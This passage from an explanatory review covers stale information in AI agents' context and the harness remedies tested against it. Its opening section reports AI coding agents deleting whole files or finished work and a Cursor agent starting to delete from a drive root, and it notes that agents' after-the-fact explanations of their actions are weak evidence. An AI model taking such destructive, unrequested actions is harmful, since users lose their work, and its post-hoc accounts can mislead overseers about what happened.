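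### Limits of the evidence

Large losses are much more likely to become news than small ones like those described in the Hacker News discussion. Several people there said that Claude had deleted a whole file when they asked it to remove one function or test. Another wrote that it had deleted the finished files for a task already ticked off on a list, then redone the task. People who had saved their work in Git could undo such damage. There is also no count of similar sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the incidents can't provide an error rate.

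Several articles about one incident may add little evidence if they share a source. The stories about Yue's inbox depend on her posts and screenshots. Both TechRadar articles depend on one deleted post, although they give different accounts of what the agent overlooked.

An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, even when it sounds candid. One Hacker News commenter argued that a model asked why it did something only plays the part of a person answering. Another replied that the model can at least read its context, which some interfaces hide from the user, and may find a clue there faster than a person would. A third suggested giving the model an invented history and asking it to explain its actions, and predicted that it would give reasons for things it had never done. An explanation can suggest where to look in the log, but the model produces it after the event by interpreting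 the record. Gemini qualified its explanation with "likely", whereas the incident database's summary refers to a failed command without qualification.

A July 2026 post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, gives a fuller record of an incident. An agent tried to delete a temporary folder, but a misplaced backslash made Windows start deleting from the root of the drive. The post includes the exact command, the folder it ran in, its exit code, and its start and end times, which were 41 seconds apart. The error output lists other projects and program files, which shows that the command reached far beyond the temporary folder. But the command ran in a quiet mode that prints only failures, so the log omits the files that Windows did delete.

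## Experiments that keep an agent's information up to date

By running the same tasks with and without a remedy, researchers can learn what an agent would have done with correct information, which an incident report can't show. If the agent recovers when they correct only the outdated text in its context, that text probably caused the failure. Most remedies change several things at once, however, so researchers have to test the parts separately.

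Some remedies improve the timing of checks, as training did in TicToc, or stop an action just before the agent takes it, as the browser monitor did. Others change what is in the agent's context when it chooses its next action.

### Repairing old tool results

Concord, by Liu and colleagues, repairs tool results already in the context. For each result, it records the source, the version, the part the agent read and the result's place in the context. When a source changes, Concord looks up every result that came from it and checks whether the change overlaps the part the agent read. It can then replace the old text with the current text, add a warning, hide the result from later prompts, or make the agent read the source again.

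The tested version handles local files. It patches small changes in place, for instance when the text has the same number of tokens and at most a fifth of them differ. For larger changes, it hides the old text and prompts the agent to reread the file. In the shop example, the change from 100 to 50 would count as small, so the agent's earlier reading of the configuration file would be updated to show 50.

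Liu and colleagues tested Concord on their 40 HotpotQA questions, in which the agent reads a false version of a document and the original text then replaces it. The agents could inspect files only by searching for and reading them. In one condition, they got no help. In another, a one-line alert named the changed file without saying what had changed. In a third, the agent had to use a tool that showed the old and new wording before it could answer. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

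| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Difference report | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |

All three models answered every question correctly when the documents never changed, so the questions were not too hard. When the documents changed and the models had no help, they gave 61 fewer correct answers in total. With the difference report, they answered 46 of these correctly. They answered the remaining 15 correctly only with Concord, which also removed the old wording from the context.

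The agents had to look at the correct wording before they could answer, so missing information can't explain those 15 errors. The old wording may still have influenced them. In *When Old Facts Return*, models gave outdated answers more often when the context contained the old value next to the new one. Alternatively, the extra tool calls may have distracted the agents. GLM called the difference tool at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks.

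### Why an alert is often not enough

The logs of GLM's runs show why the alert worked only some of the time. In 18 runs, the agent reread a file after the alert, and it answered correctly in 17. In 8 runs, it had the alert in its context but didn't reread a file, and only 2 answers were correct. In the other 14, the alert arrived only as the agent tried to submit its answer. It didn't reread a file in those runs either, and 4 answers were correct.

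In 16 of the 17 failures with an alert, the agent never read the file again. Agents that ignored the alert did no better than those that got none, with 6 of 22 correct answers compared with 15 of 40. The agents chose whether to read again, so the runs with a second read may have differed in other ways, such as having easier questions. But the explanation is simple, because a second read gave the agent the correct text, whereas the alert only indicated that a file had changed.

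The result also shows that GLM rarely kept the old value once it had seen the new one, unlike the household agents that overlooked what they had just observed and the ReScopeBench agents whose notes stayed wrong after they had read the new folder. GLM's HotpotQA tasks were much shorter, averaging fewer than five steps, and each question depended on only a few facts.

### What Concord leaves unrepaired

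Liu and colleagues tested Concord on only forty short tasks with one kind of change, and they don't claim that it would work perfectly elsewhere. The timing of the changes was also artificial. In 28 of GLM's 40 runs without help, the test software restored at least one document only when the agent tried to answer, so the agent had little chance to notice.

The tested version of Concord detects only changes made through one particular editing tool, so it would miss a change that a developer made to the configuration file in an ordinary text editor. To catch such changes, Concord would need to watch the file system or check the files at intervals, and it could still miss a rapid change between two checks.

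Concord also doesn't correct what an agent has concluded from an old observation. Suppose the shop's agent reads that the threshold is 100 and plans to write "Spend 100 for free shipping" on the checkout page. If the threshold then changes to 50, Concord can update the agent's earlier reading of the file, but the plan still contains 100. Such conclusions have little time to build up in a short test, but after several hours the agent's summaries and plans may repeat an old figure many times.

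Changing earlier text also means the provider has to redo its computation for everything after the change, and token totals don't include this extra computation.

### Working out what an edit has made false

Concord compares an observation with its source. StateTape, by Yu and colleagues, instead uses the agent's edits to work out which parts of the agent's context may have become false. It doesn't need a language model to do this. It keeps a code graph, which maps the calls between the project's functions, methods and classes. After every edit, it logs the functions that the agent removed or rewrote and those whose calls now lead somewhere else. It then marks every record in the context that covers a logged function.

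A small model called the manager decides what to do with each marked record. It can:

- replace the record with the current code;
- remove it and leave a short note naming the functions that changed;
- replace an old test result with a request to run the test again;
- keep it, if it is still correct.

The manager can also remove text that is true but no longer useful. It can fetch code the agent has not read by following calls up to two steps away from the changed functions.

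In the earlier example, where load_config was rewritten to parse YAML instead of JSON, StateTape replaces the agent's old copy of the function. The manager removes the JSON helper, which load_config no longer calls, and fetches the new YAML function and start_server.

Yu and colleagues tested StateTape with three Claude models in Claude Code and three GPT-5.6 models in Codex. They used SWE-EVO, SWE-bench Pro and SlopCodeBench, a set of 36 programming problems that an agent works through in stages. They also tested four other ways of managing the context, including a text-only manager that receives short previews of recent reads and searches and can only delete them. The table shows the average gain in resolve rate over the unmodified agent, in percentage points.

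| Method | SWE-EVO | SlopCodeBench | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking old observations | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Summaries | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| CORVUS | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Text-only manager | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| StateTape | 4.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

StateTape had the highest score in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, which is unlikely to happen by chance, but the individual margins were small. With each of the six agents, it solved just one more of the 48 SWE-EVO tasks than the best alternative. On SWE-bench Pro, it led masking by 0.3 points with two of the agents. The manager used only 2.6% as many tokens as the main agents.

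### How much of the gain comes from outdated text

StateTape removes outdated text, clears unneeded text and adds missing code, so its total gain doesn't measure the harm from outdated text alone. Yu and colleagues replaced one component at a time, using Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the average resolve rate across the three benchmarks.

| Version | Average resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 38.1 |
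| StateTape, tracking whole files instead of functions | 39.7 |
| StateTape, with a model judging from the text what is outdated | 40.0 |
| StateTape without the manager | 41.1 |
| Full StateTape | 43.0 |

The version without the manager comes closest to testing the effect of outdated text alone. It refreshes or removes the marked records, but it doesn't fetch unread code or remove text that is still true. It produced 2.9 of the full system's 4.9 points of improvement, so more than half of the gain seems to come from dealing with outdated records. Part of this could be due to a shorter context, since masking also helped a little. The estimate is for one model, and the 4.1-point gain on SWE-EVO amounts to two tasks.

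The agent lost most of the benefit in the other two versions because they didn't reliably identify the right records. One used a log of whole files, which can't distinguish an edit to one function from an edit that only moves the functions below it. The other had a model read the old records, but a record's wording doesn't show whether a later edit made it false.

In a separate test of the same selectivity on TraceBench, StateTape cleared 74.2% of the unneeded text and found 68.1% of the missing text. It removed about six unneeded tokens for every needed one, whereas deleting the entire context would have removed fewer than three.

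StateTape logs only the agent's own edits, so if a colleague changed load_config without telling the agent, the agent would keep the old copy. The gains are therefore evidence only about the agent's own changes.

### Reloading files before every step

In *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), when an agent asks for a file, the harness adds the file to a list and puts only a short marker in the history. Before each step, it loads the current contents of every listed file and places them at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't have to work out which edit affects which record. The agent gets one copy of each file, which is current at the start of the step regardless of who last changed it. Unlike the tested version of Concord, CORVUS would pick up an edit that a developer made by hand.

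Ordinary agents often reread files. In one set of runs, 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads were repeats. CORVUS cut repeated reads by 22% to 86%, depending on the model and benchmark. The next table shows the average number of steps per task on SWE-PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in several programming languages, and the share of tasks solved across those 382 and another 191 from SWE-bench Pro.

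| Model | Steps per task | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.9 → 11.4 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.9 → 26.0 | 25.8 → 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0 → 28.2 | 28.1 → 29.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 22.6 → 19.2 | 20.1 → 21.1 |

On SWE-PolyBench Verified, the average cost per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from $5.27 to $2.62. Success rates hardly changed, and one percentage point is only about six tasks. This suggests that old file copies more often made agents do extra work than kept them from finishing. When an edit fails because the text has changed, an agent can read the file again and continue. The savings also include the cost of copies that were redundant but still correct, so they don't measure the cost of outdated text alone.

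The position of the current files in the prompt also mattered. On 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 35% fewer steps when the files were at the end of the prompt, compared with 22% fewer when the same files were near the beginning.

CORVUS did poorly as a baseline in the StateTape tests. On SWE-bench Pro, five of the six agents had exactly the same resolve rate with it as without it. Yu and colleagues built their own version, which automatically lists every file the agent reads, whereas in the original the agent adds files with a separate tool. The comparison also leaves out lower cost, the main benefit that Zheng and colleagues claim. Still, the average gains in success rate were similar in the two papers, at about half a point in the original tests and about one point in the later ones.

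CORVUS also does less than StateTape. It leaves old test results in the history, and the agent still has to work out which unread files it needs. The benchmarks include no edits by other people, so they don't test the advantage CORVUS should have when an agent shares a project with a developer.

### Refusing edits based on an old read

A harness can also leave the old text in place and block some of the actions that depend on it. In November 2025, Feldman's *Fix stale edits* added a write guard of this kind to the agent in Zed, a code editor. When the agent reads a file, Zed records when the file was last modified. If that time has changed when the agent tries to edit the file, Zed rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again.

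Zed also rejects an edit if the user has unsaved changes in the file, and returns a message asking the agent to have the user save them. After a successful edit, Zed updates the recorded modification time so that the agent's own change doesn't block its next edit. The modification-time check can reject harmless edits because a file's modification time may change when its contents don't.

Claude Code is more permissive. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent can edit a file that has changed since the agent last read it if the text it wants to replace still matches exactly and unambiguously, and if Claude Code can read the file without asking the user for permission. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that the agent rereads it before making edits that depend on the surrounding text.

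Suppose the shop's agent tries to change the currency in the configuration file after someone has lowered the free-shipping threshold in the same file. Zed would reject the edit, and the agent would probably see the new threshold when it reread the file. Claude Code would allow the edit because the currency line is unchanged. The agent would learn that something else had changed, but it would have to reread the file to find out what. In the Concord experiment, GLM often failed to take that step after an alert.

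Even a strict guard misses some edits based on old information. In Feldman's version, reading a few lines updates the recorded time for the whole file, so an agent can pass the check after rereading only the top of a file, even if its copy of the bottom is outdated. The list of recorded times also starts empty when a user reopens a saved conversation. The conversation still contains the old file contents, but Zed has no recorded time to compare with the current modification time until the agent reads the file again.

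Neither a write guard nor Claude Code's exact-match check stops an agent from answering questions or editing other files based on an old read. A write guard also doesn't cover changes made through a shell command instead of the editing tool. A rejected edit helps only if the agent then reads the file instead of retrying the same edit.

Feldman's tests confirm that Zed rejects an edit after an outside change, but they don't measure whether agents complete more tasks. The best experimental evidence for such checks still comes from the version-checking system for teams of agents, which raised their score from 65.4% to 82.5%. That system also had agents leave explanatory comments, so the checks may not account for the whole gain.

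### Giving the agent a written picture

An agent can have a current copy of every file and still forget which parts of a job it has finished. Several systems therefore keep a written description of the situation for the agent to use when choosing its next action.

*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 tasks that each require coordinated changes to several files in a Python project. With the most detailed instructions, which listed the files to change, the coding agent SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 27% of the tasks. A developer with shorter instructions and five minutes per task solved 87%. Gautam and colleagues also took tasks the agent had solved separately and combined them in groups of three. The agent solved none of the combined tasks.

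They then built a state-aware agent, which receives a description of the current state as well as its actions and their results. It solved 43.9% more tasks than the original, a relative gain that would raise an average success rate of about 20% to about 29%. These results are now mainly of historical interest. In a later conference poster, Gautam and colleagues report success rates of 31% for a newer version of SWE-agent and 76% for a custom agent that used "reasoning oversight".

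*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also records how certain each part of the description is. One model lists short claims about the environment, such as where an object is, and gives each claim one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model uses the goal, this list and the latest observation to choose the next action, without seeing the full history. Singh and colleagues trained both models together by reinforcement learning, using a text adventure called Quest.

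The agents played Quest and two other text games, which involve finding a treasure and cooking a meal. The table shows average success rates across the three games for two small models.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with only two labels | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with an untrained belief model | 51.3 | 56.7 |
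| Agent-BRACE with a plain summary | 39.4 | 45.3 |

Agent-BRACE gained 14.5 points with the smaller model and 5.3 with the larger one, although on the cooking game the larger one did worse than the agent with full history. Both models did worse with an untrained belief model or a plain summary than when they kept the history, so a written description evidently helps only if it is good enough to make up for the history it leaves out.

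The certainty labels improved during a game but were still not very accurate. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. For Qwen3-4B on Quest, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.28. That is still slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every claim a 50% chance, although the paper describes it as well below chance level. The conversion probably makes the labels look worse than they are, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero.

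### Checking the written picture

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for errors in the agent's description of its environment. The system, PoS (Progression of States), keeps this description as a structured list of objects, their condition and the relations between them, along with what the agent still has to find out or do. The agent proposes an update after each observation. The same model, in a second role called the Belief Sentinel, then looks for contradictions within the description, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and between the description and the evidence. The agent revises its update before it acts.

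PoS also checks whether the agent keeps acting without making progress. If so, it restricts the agent's next choices, for instance by ruling out an action that has had no effect.

The experiments used three models on household tasks in ALFWorld, office tasks in LOCA-bench, and tasks that involved diagnosing software faults and patients. PoS had the highest overall score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows success rates on the household and office tasks with the full history, with PoS without the consistency check, and with the complete system.

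| Model | ALFWorld: history / unchecked / complete (%) | LOCA-bench: history / unchecked / complete (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7 / 73.9 / 88.8 | 43.6 / 44.6 / 56.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.3 / 91.8 / 94.0 | 69.7 / 67.4 / 74.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.3 / 94.8 / 97.0 | 62.9 / 62.7 / 70.9 |

On the office tasks, an unchecked description was about as good as the full history for two models and slightly worse for Kimi-K3, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the check. The check mattered much less for diagnosing patients, where leaving it out lowered performance by less than one percentage point.

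With the complete system, Qwen3.7-Plus used about 1.8 million tokens per case on the software faults, five times as many as with the full history, and its accuracy rose from 24.3% to 38.8%. Most of these tokens were used to write and check the description. An ordinary agent might also improve with five times as many tokens, for example if it could attempt each case several times.

### When the written picture goes stale

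A written description becomes outdated when the environment changes and the agent receives no new observation. Suppose the shop's agent has recorded that the threshold is 100, with the configuration file as evidence. If the threshold then changes to 50 without the agent being notified, the Belief Sentinel would find no contradiction, because the entry agrees with everything the agent has observed. The check can catch errors in how the agent recorded its observations, but the agent can detect the new threshold only by rereading the file.

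The certainty labels in Agent-BRACE could help if they weakened over time. In the earlier example, where the threshold had a 1% chance of changing at each step, "confirmed" would no longer be justified after 20 steps. However, the text games do little to teach the model this because hardly anything in them changes unless the agent acts. As a game of Quest went on, the share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%.

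A written description can make an error easier to correct if each fact appears in only one place, but it can also make the error harder to notice. In Agent-BRACE, the model that chooses the action sees only the list and the latest observation, so it can't check an entry against the original file reading or see how old that reading is. A harness that keeps both the history and the description has to update both. Concord, for example, could correct the file reading while the description still gave the threshold as 100.

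PoS stores each entry's origin and, where available, its supporting evidence. A harness could use this information to find entries that depend on a changed file, much as Concord finds old tool results. Liu and colleagues leave this problem to future work and expect it to be harder than repairing tool results, because one conclusion may depend on several observations and earlier conclusions.
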